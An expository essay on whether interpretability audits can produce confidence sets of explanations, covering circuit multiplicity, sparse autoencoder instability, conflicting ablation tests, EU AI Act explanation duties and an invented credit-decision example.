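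The number of explanations for a behaviour depends on when two circuits count as the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that mechanistic interpretability has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They study how to tell whether two models share an interpretation.

Counting every distinct set of connections gives the most explanations, but many can differ only in connections that barely matter. If a small core produces most of the behaviour, adding different harmless connections to it creates many circuits that all pass. Counting sets of components gives fewer explanations but can hide real failures. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions were only about 12% accurate. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the same components, accuracy rose to about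 97%. A company could therefore report a nearly perfect circuit while specifying only a fraction of the connections it needs.

An auditor could instead group circuits by what they compute, treating two as one explanation if they still agree on new kinds of input and after further ablations. By that standard, the 15 copying circuits from each larger Pythia model appear to be one explanation. This grouping does not settle whether different groups are rivals in the statistical sense, but it prevents an auditor from presenting 15 versions of one mechanism as 15 explanations.

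The name task could provide such a test. Wang and colleagues added a sentence so that Mary and John each appeared twice, and GPT-2 then scored the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. If the three-connection chain only lowers the score of the more frequent name, it could not distinguish between the names in these sentences and would be wrong about half the time. An auditor who found this would have good reason to reject the chain as an explanation of GPT-2, despite its 86.7% accuracy on the original sentences.

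## Where the comparison with regression breaks down

The guarantee behind a confidence set of models assumes a fixed list of variables, one true subset of them, an agreed test and random errors of a known kind. It also requires that the analyst can test every small subset. Researchers who look for circuits in a neural network also compare subsets, but they have to choose the variables, the test and the source of randomness themselves, and they can test only a tiny share of the subsets.

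### No fixed list of variables

A network comes without a data table, so researchers have to decide what its variables are. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write that researchers first hoped to use neurons and attention heads. These were hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers now instead learn a new list of variables, called features, from the network's activity.

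The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activity at one point in a language model as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For an activity vector x, it computes a strength fⱼ, which is zero or positive, for each of m features. It then rebuilds x as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + a constant vector,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and has length 1. In the original version, training minimizes the average over many texts of

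(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The second term is the lasso penalty, and if the directions were fixed, finding the best strengths would be a lasso problem. But an autoencoder also learns the directions, which is like creating the columns of the data table while fitting the regression. Its loss, unlike the lasso's, can therefore have many local minima that are worse than the best solution, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights.

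Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an autoencoder's features depend on its starting weights. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 features, on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees), both where the autoencoder reads the model's activity and where it rebuilds it. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

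Training more autoencoders did not quickly complete the list. When nine were trained, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned counterpart in the second autoencoder was almost perpendicular to it.

The version with the lasso penalty was more stable than a popular newer one, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller, lasso-type autoencoders had found that more than 90% of features were shared. More training data also helps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), the share of features that closely matched those of a reference autoencoder rose from 2% to 29% when the training data grew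 from 5 million to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words). Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activity nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders will learn the same features, given enough data, if training finds the best solution and every best solution has the same features. The last condition is in doubt. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little and lie in subspaces that do recur from run to run. The disagreement may therefore resemble two maps of one town, one with a grid that runs north and east and the other with a grid that runs northeast and northwest. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know what information a network holds, but it does not help to build a confidence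 set, because the set lists subsets of features, which correspond to the axes of the grid.

Even a stable list of features could be the wrong one. Leask and colleagues call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further, and they found that the lists autoencoders learn also fail to be complete or indivisible. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2 small and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller lists had been incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

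An example from the same paper shows how the penalty can cause such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one can learn nine, one for each combination. Let the directions for "blue" and "square" be perpendicular, with a strength of 1 each when the network reads about a blue square. The penalty is then 2λ for the six-feature autoencoder but only about 1.41λ for the nine-feature one, which represents the same activity with a single feature of strength √2. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, so training favours the nine combinations, although the network itself uses six parts.

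An auditor can still choose one autoencoder and test subsets of its features. No subset can include a feature that the autoencoder did not learn, so the result has the same weakness as a medical study that did not measure a signal variable. The encompassing model, which contains all the features, also only approximates the full network, so a small subset could match its output and still miss something the network does.

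### Explanations in words

Some questions that auditors care about can be answered with a sentence, such as "the model took the task for a test", but not with a subset of components. Investigations of unwanted behaviour, for example, often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-term goal of fully decomposing networks into understandable parts and now gives more weight to current safety work, including such investigations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar move that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

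Nobody can list every sentence that might explain a behaviour. Two different sentences can mean the same thing, and one added word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so there is no equivalent of dropping a variable from a regression to see whether the fit gets worse.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, nevertheless defines a set of text explanations, modelled on the tolerance set. If E is an explanation and E* is the true one, the set is

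The set contains every E whose distance from E* is at most θ and for which a model guided by E predicts almost as well as the best model.

The second condition can be tested when the true explanation, E*, is known. Li simulated credit scores from a formula and asked GPT-4o to predict them. GPT-4o's typical error was 5.97 points with no explanation, 3.36 with an explanation that contained 10% noise, and 0.81 with the true explanation. Li could add a known amount of noise only because Li had written the formula. Auditors can't run this test because they don't have E*, which is also why they need the confidence set.

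Li connects the two conditions by assuming that a badly unfaithful explanation cannot lead to nearly optimal predictions by accident. Near-copies violate this assumption because an explanation that names the wrong one still predicts almost perfectly on ordinary data.

Li's method generates explanations by rewording the prompt and hiding a random 20% of the variables in each round. Li proves that it recovers the whole set under explicit conditions, but the set still depends on the unknown E*. The method covers only data in tables, and Li makes no causal claims for it. An auditor could collect several explanations of what a chatbot was "thinking" in this way, but would not know which plausible ones were missing.

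### Rivals and joint causes

The models in a regression confidence set contradict one another. The model {x₁} implies that x₂ has no effect, and {x₂} implies that x₁ has none. If both have an effect, the true model is {x₁, x₂}. At most one model in the set can therefore be the true sparse model, so "one of these" is the correct reading of the set.

"Circuit A can produce the answer" and "circuit B can produce the answer" may both be true of the same network at the same time. If both circuits contribute to the answer, a report that it comes from either A or B is wrong, and the auditor should report both.

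Removing the circuits separately and then together can help to tell these cases apart. Suppose that A and B each give the right answer when they run alone, and that the full network scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one. The table shows three possible results:

| Lead without A | Lead without B | Lead without both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Both contribute |
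| 4 | 4 | 0 | Either one is enough |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | The network depends on A, and B works only in isolation |

In the second row, the auditor would also have to check whether both circuits are active in the undamaged network or one takes over only when the other fails, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. The third row resembles Chen and colleagues' two circuits for the name task in one respect: the second circuit worked alone, but GPT-2 failed without the first.

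Circuits of different sizes can also all be right. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 attention heads on the name task. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on an altered sentence, restored the activity the circuit's heads had on the original sentence, and measured how much of the right name's lead returned. All five recovered between 96% and 97% of it.

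These five circuits would be competing answers if they were regression models, but the smallest correctly describes the last step of the computation, and a larger one can correctly describe more of the steps leading to it. The smallest circuit consists of name mover heads, which act at the end. Their activity on the original sentence already contains the results of the earlier heads, so restoring it restores those results too. An auditor who kept only the smallest passing circuit would lose the part that identifies which name is repeated.

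### Tests that disagree

If an analyst assumes a linear regression with normal errors, the F-test is the standard way to compare a subset of the predictors with the full model. No comparable theory determines how to test a circuit. When researchers ablate the activity outside a circuit, they have to choose what to replace it with and how to compare the circuit's output with the full network's. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that the choice of ablation changes how faithful a circuit appears to be.

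In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether faithfulness scores at least put circuits in the right order. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of connections. Their main faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit matched the full network's probabilities on 100 prompts. They then counted how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer on 100 new prompts, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the full network. Here they always replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from another prompt, a method called resampling.

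The experiments used four automated discovery methods on four tasks in ordinary language models. When the faithfulness score also used resampling, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. Most of these reversals were small, with an average loss between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. With 100 prompts, one point can come from a single prompt, so some of the reversals are probably due to chance.

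The differences were much larger when the faithfulness score used another kind of ablation. In one task, the network completes a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits for this task by swapping connections in and out of a published one. The worse circuit scored higher in 4% of pairs with resampling, and in 53% when activity outside the circuit was set to zero. In that 53%, the higher-scoring circuit was worse by an average of 26 points.

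These results show that two tests can disagree badly, but not which is right. Geng and colleagues' standard for a better circuit also depends on resampling, so a score based on resampling has a built-in advantage over one based on zeros. Changing the formula does not solve the problem either, since three different faithfulness measures all scored the worse circuit higher in about 8% of comparisons among circuits from the automated methods.

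Geng and colleagues trace the reversals to how ablation changes the inputs to components inside the circuit. They selected 100 reversals that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original activity outside the circuits, without changing the circuits. This corrected the order in 96 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. They tried up to 50 random selections per case and counted a success if any of them worked on both sets of prompts. A few outside signals can therefore determine which circuit looks better, but the result does not give auditors a rule for choosing those signals.

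If one auditor replaces activity with averages and another replaces it with zeros, they may get different lists of circuits from the same network and prompts without either making a mistake. A set of circuits therefore needs to be labeled with the replacement method used, whereas a regression set mostly needs no such label.

### What could vary from sample to sample

Coverage refers to repeated samples, which in a medical study would contain other people with other errors in their responses. A trained network has fixed weights and usually no such errors, so an auditor who wants to make a 95% statement about it must first decide what would change if someone repeated the audit:

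| What changes | What a 95% statement would describe |
|---|---|
| The prompts | How the circuit does on other prompts of the same kind |
| The activity that replaces the rest of the network | How the circuit does under other replacements of the same kind |
| The discovery method's random numbers | Which circuits this method tends to find |
| The network's starting weights in training | Other networks trained the same way |

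Only the first two describe how well a given circuit accounts for the network under audit. The third describes a search method, and the fourth concerns networks that the company may never have built.

In a second paper from 2025, Méloux and colleagues treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation and measured how much its results vary. They studied EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the circuits changed markedly even when Méloux and colleagues only paraphrased the prompts.

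A researcher who publishes one circuit without reporting this variation leaves out a source of uncertainty. But a list of the circuits from repeated runs is not a confidence set, just as the list from a bootstrapped lasso is not. An auditor also cannot get coverage by testing each circuit against the full network on ever more prompts, because the test would eventually reject almost all of them, as it did with surrogates.

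### Searches that cannot finish

Some of the most useful statements about a confidence set apply to every model in it, such as the finding that every osteoarthritis model contained at least one of two genes. Such a statement is reliable only if the analyst has tested all the candidate subsets, which is possible with 15 or 20 variables.

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections, so the number of possible circuits has nearly 10,000 digits. Limiting the size of the circuits helps less than limiting model size does in regression, because there are still about 5.7 trillion circuits of three connections. A computer that tested a thousand per second would need about 180 years. Chen and colleagues found one chain of three connections that gives the right name in most sentences, but nobody has checked whether others do too.

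A search can prove that a set has at least a certain number of members, because an auditor can test each circuit it finds, but it cannot show that there are no more. Suppose an auditor runs a random search 100 times and every circuit it returns contains the same attention head. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that this search finds a circuit without that head in fewer than 3% of runs. Circuits without the head may still be common among all those that would pass the test.

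Repeating the search may not help, because every run can miss the same solutions. Maleki and colleagues describe a version of this problem in sparse regression, where the solutions with low error can form separate clusters with only worse solutions between them. Methods that improve a solution step by step tend to stay in the cluster where they start, and a random start usually leads to a cluster that does not contain the true model. Using a different measure of error can sometimes remove the barrier between clusters. No one has shown that circuits form such clusters, but many discovery methods also work by small improvements, so an auditor has no reason to assume that a failed search has covered every possible circuit.

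An auditor could instead reduce the list first, as Yavuz did with 12 neurons, and test every subset of what remains. The results would support statements about all the subsets of those components, but not about the rest of the network.

### Confidence intervals for a stated test

Asiaee's method restores the part of the theory about sampling error. The auditor first states which prompts the claim covers, which interventions to make and how to score each result between 0 and 1. The target is the average score over all such prompts and interventions. Because the auditor samples the prompts and interventions at random, ordinary statistics applies even though the network is not random.

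If the auditor fixes the number of trials n in advance, the true average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 trials and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.03. But auditors often look at the results as they arrive and stop when they seem clear, which invalidates this interval. To allow for any number of looks, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), and the margin grows to 0.07.

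A second method gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the average, it simulates a gambler who bets against that value at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler is unlikely to multiply the starting money by 20, so the method rules out every value against which the gambler does. On the name task, this reduced the margin after 2,000 trials from 0.07 to 0.005. For each of the five circuits, 118 trials or fewer were enough to show an average recovery of at least 90%.

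An auditor could use these intervals to build a tolerance set, with a known error rate, of all the candidate circuits that provably score above 0.90. With the fixed-n formula, testing a million candidates instead of one at the same precision and a 5% overall error rate takes only about 4.7 times as many trials per candidate. However, someone still has to find the candidates, and each needs its own trials.

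The intervals also do not determine which test to use. In another experiment, Asiaee cut a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and compared the small version with the original. Each trial replaced the activity of some of the remaining units with values from another image. The two versions agreed in 99% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, and in 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct for their own test, so a company that chose the test could choose which figure to report. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a stated quantity but cannot establish that the quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

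### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

Anani and colleagues address a different source of variation, the examples from which a discovery method learns a circuit. They delete each example with probability p, run the method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component goes into the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and stays out if it is absent from more than a share τ. The procedure makes no decision about the other components and leaves them out too.

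With 99.9% confidence, each decision would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For images, Anani and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. With the same τ, protecting against five changes would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large collection. For larger collections, they report guarantees that cover up to 59 changes.

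This restores a limited form of the repeated-sampling guarantee. It protects against small changes to the examples but not against a different ablation or discovery method, and a stable circuit can be wrong in the same way every time. If two heads replace each other from run to run, the procedure can leave out both, as stability selection can. An auditor could spot such cases from the list of undecided components, so that list is worth reporting alongside the circuit.

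Anani and colleagues present their circuits' accuracy as evidence that the circuits capture the right concept. On the name task, their circuit matched the ordinary method's perfect accuracy with 58% fewer connections. The image results are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time, while circuits for individual classes averaged 94%, so the circuits did not reproduce the network's behaviour. The test also scored each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles.

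### Models trained on named concepts

A third repair supplies the fixed list of variables by building it into the network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. They first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a description, and labelled the training text with them. They then placed a layer between the main body of the network and its output, so that the score of each possible next word is exactly

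score = sum of the contributions of the concepts + remainder.

The remainder is whatever the named concepts do not account for. Madsen and colleagues report that the design reduces performance only slightly. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and the named concepts accounted for more of the prediction as the models grew. If the company retrained the model from different starting weights, the contributions would change but the list of concepts would not, so an auditor could compare the two versions concept by concept.

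The exact sum also makes a complete search easy for a single output. Suppose four concepts contribute 3.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 to a word's score and everything else contributes nothing. An auditor can sort the contributions to find every pair that accounts for at least 60% of the total. Three pairs do, each combining the largest contribution with one of the others. All four concepts contribute, so these pairs are not competing explanations. A list of the four concepts with their sizes would be shorter and more informative than the set of pairs.

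Madsen and colleagues themselves describe limits to the guarantee. A variable labelled "sports" may also carry hidden information about gender, so that its contribution is correct but its label is misleading. The designers also choose the list, and another library could divide the same prediction differently. An auditor cannot apply the method to a model that a company has already trained in the usual way. The exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to output. If the concept "fraud" contributed most to a refusal, an auditor would again have to search through neurons, heads and connections to find out why the network had activated it.

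## What an auditor should ask for

A company that has to explain an AI system can usually satisfy the request with one explanation. Whether an auditor can insist on more depends on the law, a contract or a technical standard. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, for example, requires companies to explain what it calls high-risk systems, which include credit scoring.

### What EU law requires

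*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides the Act's explanation duties into three layers. The provider, the company that develops a system, must prepare technical documentation and give users instructions for interpreting the outputs. The deployer, such as a bank that uses the system to score applicants, must explain decisions to the people they affect.

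artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* reproduces the list of what the technical documentation must contain. The provider has to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimizes for, and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need in order to interpret the outputs, and must include all test reports, dated and signed.

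Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the article from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

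Neither Article 86 nor Annex IV specifies whether one explanation is enough. Article 86 uses the plural "explanations" but does not require a bank to mention other explanations that fit equally well. Annex IV requires all the test reports but does not explicitly require a list of the explanations the provider tried and dropped.

The wording of a request can therefore matter. Under Article 99(5), a company that gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and mid-sized companies). A single explanation is arguably a complete reply if the authority asks for "an explanation", but a company asked for every explanation that passed a stated test risks the fine if it leaves some out. A private auditor would have to put the same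 request into the contract.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including the documentation duty, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. A rejected applicant may therefore be unable to rely on Article 86 today, and may remain unable to for as long as the bank keeps an older model.

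Common explanation methods may also fall short of these duties. Sovrano and colleagues rated ten of them from 1 to 5 on properties that the Act seems to require. Five, including LIME, got the lowest rating for stability, so two very similar applicants could receive different reasons. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement of the literature, not on new measurements.

### Thousands of analyses of one network

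Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts would file the same statement about the same network, using the name task in GPT-2 small. Mahale defined a specification as one complete set of analytic choices and took every option from a published implementation. The options were seven discovery objectives, 22 combinations of ablation and replacement data, two prompt wordings, five samples of prompts, four metrics and three thresholds. They combine into 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840.

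In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV. The statement named the part of the network that dominated the circuit and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed:

| Statement | Share of the 7,561 |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
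| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Four other statements | 9.0% |

The two commonest statements contradict each other about where the behaviour arises. Mahale measures the overall disagreement with the flip rate, which is the probability that two different specifications, chosen at random, give different statements. If N specifications give a statement and n₁, n₂, … of them give each version, then

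flip rate = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)].

For example, if six of ten specifications give one statement and four give another, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 53%. In Mahale's study the rate was 73.2%, and the highest possible value with nine statements is about 89%. If all analysts agreed on one metric, the rate would fall to 59%. If they agreed on any other single choice instead, it would stay at 70% or more.

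Mahale proposes a criterion for whether a provider should file such a statement. If α is the tolerated share of disagreement, the provider can file the commonest statement only if

share of specifications that give the commonest statement ≥ 1 − α.

Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The most common statement had a share of 41.1%, too low for any of these tolerances. Mahale also tested statements written for a person affected by a decision, which name the part of the input that mattered most. Even the simplest form, which had only two possible versions, reached a share of 72.9%.

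Annex IV does not mention circuits, and a provider could describe a system's general logic at a much higher level. The study therefore shows what could happen if providers filed circuits, but it does not show that the Act requires them to.

### How much of the disagreement comes from size

Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and this difference in size explains much of the contradiction between early and late layers. Mahale's counts imply that about 87% of the "early layers, distributed" statements came from circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections. At least three quarters of the "late layers, sparse" statements came from circuits of 10. The small circuits may cover only the last step of the computation, as with Asiaee's circuits for the same task, so two analysts could make contradictory statements without disagreeing about how the network works.

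To remove this effect, Mahale limited the statement to the part of the network and compared only circuits of the same size. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance.

The 27.1% is an average over very different cases. With size held fixed but the fuller statement kept, the flip rate was between 34% and 58% for every size from 10 to 2,000 connections, and zero for 5,000 and 10,000. A provider that considered only circuits of 10,000 connections would therefore meet the criterion at any tolerance. But random selections of that size also always gave a single statement, so meeting the criterion would not show that the analysis had found anything. An auditor who uses the criterion should therefore ask for the same calculation on random circuits. Over all sizes, Mahale's circuits had a flip rate of 27%, against 42% for random circuits of the same size.

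The discarded specifications are another weakness. One metric lost 0.3% of its specifications and another lost 78%, so a single metric supplied 52% of the statements instead of a quarter. The result also depends on whether failures count as results. If they did, "no circuit found" would be the most common result at 52%, and the share for "early layers, distributed" would fall to 20%.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale does not know whether the flip rate would rise or fall in a larger model. Mahale has planned a repeat on a second model, Pythia-160m, and published the criteria for success before running it.

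### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

If Mahale's circuits all did the same computation, an auditor might not care which one a provider filed. Makou and colleagues found this kind of interchangeability in circuits for copying a sequence. Mahale argues that it does not hold for the name task, because the circuits tend to succeed on different sentences. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

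kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On average, two of Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of sentences. Chance would give about 59.7%, so kappa is 0.015.

This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. A third of the specifications produced circuits of the smallest size, which chose the right name about 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. There is no reason to expect circuits this close to chance to succeed on the same sentences. At the other extreme, circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of sentences, so kappa depends mainly on whether two circuits fail on the same few sentences. Two circuits might share the main computation and still fail on different sentences if small disturbances change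 the result in close cases.

Differences in method could also reconcile the two findings. Makou and colleagues used one discovery method and varied only how common the words were, whereas Mahale varied the objective, the ablation, the metric and the threshold. Changing those settings may produce circuits that account for different amounts of the model's behavior, even if repeated searches with the same settings produce interchangeable versions of one circuit. The studies also used different tasks and models, either of which could matter.

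A direct test would compare circuits of equal size that perform the task well in Mahale's study, checking whether they still agree on new kinds of sentences and whether their internal activity can be swapped. Neither study did this. Until someone does, a provider who dismisses a rival circuit as another version of the same mechanism should have to show that the two are interchangeable. Critics should not count the 3,218 distinct circuits in Mahale's results as 3,218 mechanisms.

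### What an auditor can do with a set

An auditor can ask for every explanation that passed a stated test, a measure of how well each one fits, and the number of candidates the company tried. The auditor can then separate the claims that hold in every explanation from those that hold in only some.

A claim that holds in every explanation does not depend on which one the company prefers. For example, the Amazon brand came first in all five imitations of Amazon's search ranking. But such a claim covers only the explanations that were found.

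Claims that hold in only some explanations are open questions, and nobody should build a safeguard on them without further tests. If a provider files "late layers, sparse" and a deployer installs a monitor for only the late layers, the deployer is relying on a claim supported by 28.5% of the specifications. With the whole list of explanations, the deployer would know to test the early layers too.

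A set also helps auditors detect selective reporting. A company that can choose among equally good models or explanations can report the most convenient one. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, consider this risk inherent in explanations produced after a model has made its decision. An auditor who has the whole set can see whether the reported explanation is typical.

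### Fixing the search in advance

A company that controls the search could also be selective about the set. The usual remedy in medicine and psychology is pre-registration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they see any results. For an audit of explanations, the plan would state which methods and settings the company will try, what counts as a pass, how it will turn results into statements, and how it will treat failures.

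For example, Mahale fixed the thresholds and published the study's plan before the main run, and drafted two abstracts so that neither outcome could be written up as a surprise. A dated log records every later change. When one objective crashed, Mahale reported the failure and did not repair the software.

Mahale also offers a protocol for companies:

1. List every option that a competent analyst could defend for each choice, and cite a source for each.
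2. Publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It should not be a language model, whose own variation would add to the disagreement.
3. Run the specifications, and calculate the flip rate and the share of the commonest statement.
4. Compare that share with the agreed tolerance.
5. Report both figures, the share of discarded specifications for each option, and a breakdown of any combined statistic.

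The protocol does not specify when the company must complete the list of options. An auditor should require the complete list before the run, because a company that has seen the results could justify leaving out options that gave awkward results.

A dated plan cannot rule out private trial runs. The auditor can reduce this problem by running the search independently, or by choosing the test prompts after the company submits its plan. A plan also doesn't guarantee a sensible analysis. Mahale's planned comparison made random circuits look more consistent than discovered ones, and only a breakdown by size showed the opposite. An auditor should therefore allow extra analyses, as long as the company labels them as such and still reports the planned ones.

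### Who should choose the alternatives

Mahale's protocol lets the company choose the options, so the regulator does not have to decide which method is correct. But the company's choice affects the result. If two methods give opposite statements, and the company lists nine minor variants of one and a single version of the other, 90% of the specifications agree and the statement passes at a tolerance of 10%. Neither the share of agreeing specifications nor the share of agreeing models in a confidence set is the probability that the statement is correct.

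An auditor with sole control could cause the reverse problem by including so many unsuitable settings that every explanation fails. It would be fairer for a standards body to publish a minimum list and for both sides to add options, with reasons, before the run. Neither side could remove an option afterwards. Variants of one method would together count as much as a single version of another method.

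The EU has time to write such a list, having postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The list may need to be shorter for smaller companies, since running thousands of specifications is practical for GPT-2 small but perhaps not for a large model. The amended Act already lets companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million use a simplified form of the Annex IV documentation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

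Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, suggest how researchers could develop the content of such standards. They start from a case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues call for three things:

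- a shared platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism at any time, not only when a journal or conference reviews a paper;
- guidelines that experts draw from this material and keep revising;
- a system that traces each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

To address selective reporting, the draft guidelines from Lan and colleagues say that researchers should test an explanation on random or complete data, not chosen examples, and report the cases where it fails. Researchers should also run the method on a meaningless baseline, such as a random network, and confirm that the result gets worse. This kind of check exposes the empty agreement among Mahale's largest circuits. As a precedent, Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a biology standard for what researchers must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes.

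The proposal is untested, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be of little use unless many researchers took part. They also don't want the guidelines treated as proof of quality, because a study that passes a checklist can look more rigorous than it is. Mahale's criterion carries the same risk if a regulator treats a pass as sufficient.

### An invented credit decision

The following case is invented. A bank's model gives a loan applicant 52 points, and approval requires 60. Under a plan fixed in advance, the auditor changes five details of the application, separately and in combination, and runs each version through the model. The effects simply add up:

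| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Repay €4,000 of debt | 6 |
| Close three accounts | 4 |
| Earn €3,000 more a year | 3 |
| Stay one more year in the same job | 2 |
| Live in the neighbouring postcode | 2 |

The bank's usual letter would give one reason, that the applicant has too much debt and too many open accounts. That reason is accurate because repaying the debt and closing the accounts would bring the score to 62. The applicant might reasonably conclude that both steps are necessary.

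A set report would list every combination of changes that reaches 60 points but would fall short if any one change were left out. Of the seven such combinations, four consist of repaying the debt and making any one of the other changes. The other three consist of closing the accounts and making two of the three remaining changes, without repaying the debt.

The applicant does not need all seven. The bank could write that every route to approval involves repaying the debt or closing the accounts, but that neither is enough alone. It could add that someone who repays the debt can keep the accounts and apply again after another year in the same job. An applicant who received only the usual letter might have closed three accounts for nothing.

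The postcode is the important entry for the auditor. Moving to the next postcode adds two points when nothing else changes, so the model uses the applicant's address. The auditor can then ask whether the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. The bank's letter contained no false statement, but it gave nobody a reason to ask this. The applicant should also learn about the postcode, even though moving house is not a practical way to get a loan, because one purpose of Article 86, as Sovrano and colleagues describe it, is to let people contest decisions.

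The set report must also state how many changes the search allowed. With a limit of two, the list would contain only the four combinations that include the debt, and the bank could truthfully report that every explanation it found involved debt. With a limit of three, the search would find at least one explanation that does not involve debt.

The effects here are additive, so the bank should publish the table of points. A list is more useful when the effect of one change depends on another and no such table exists.

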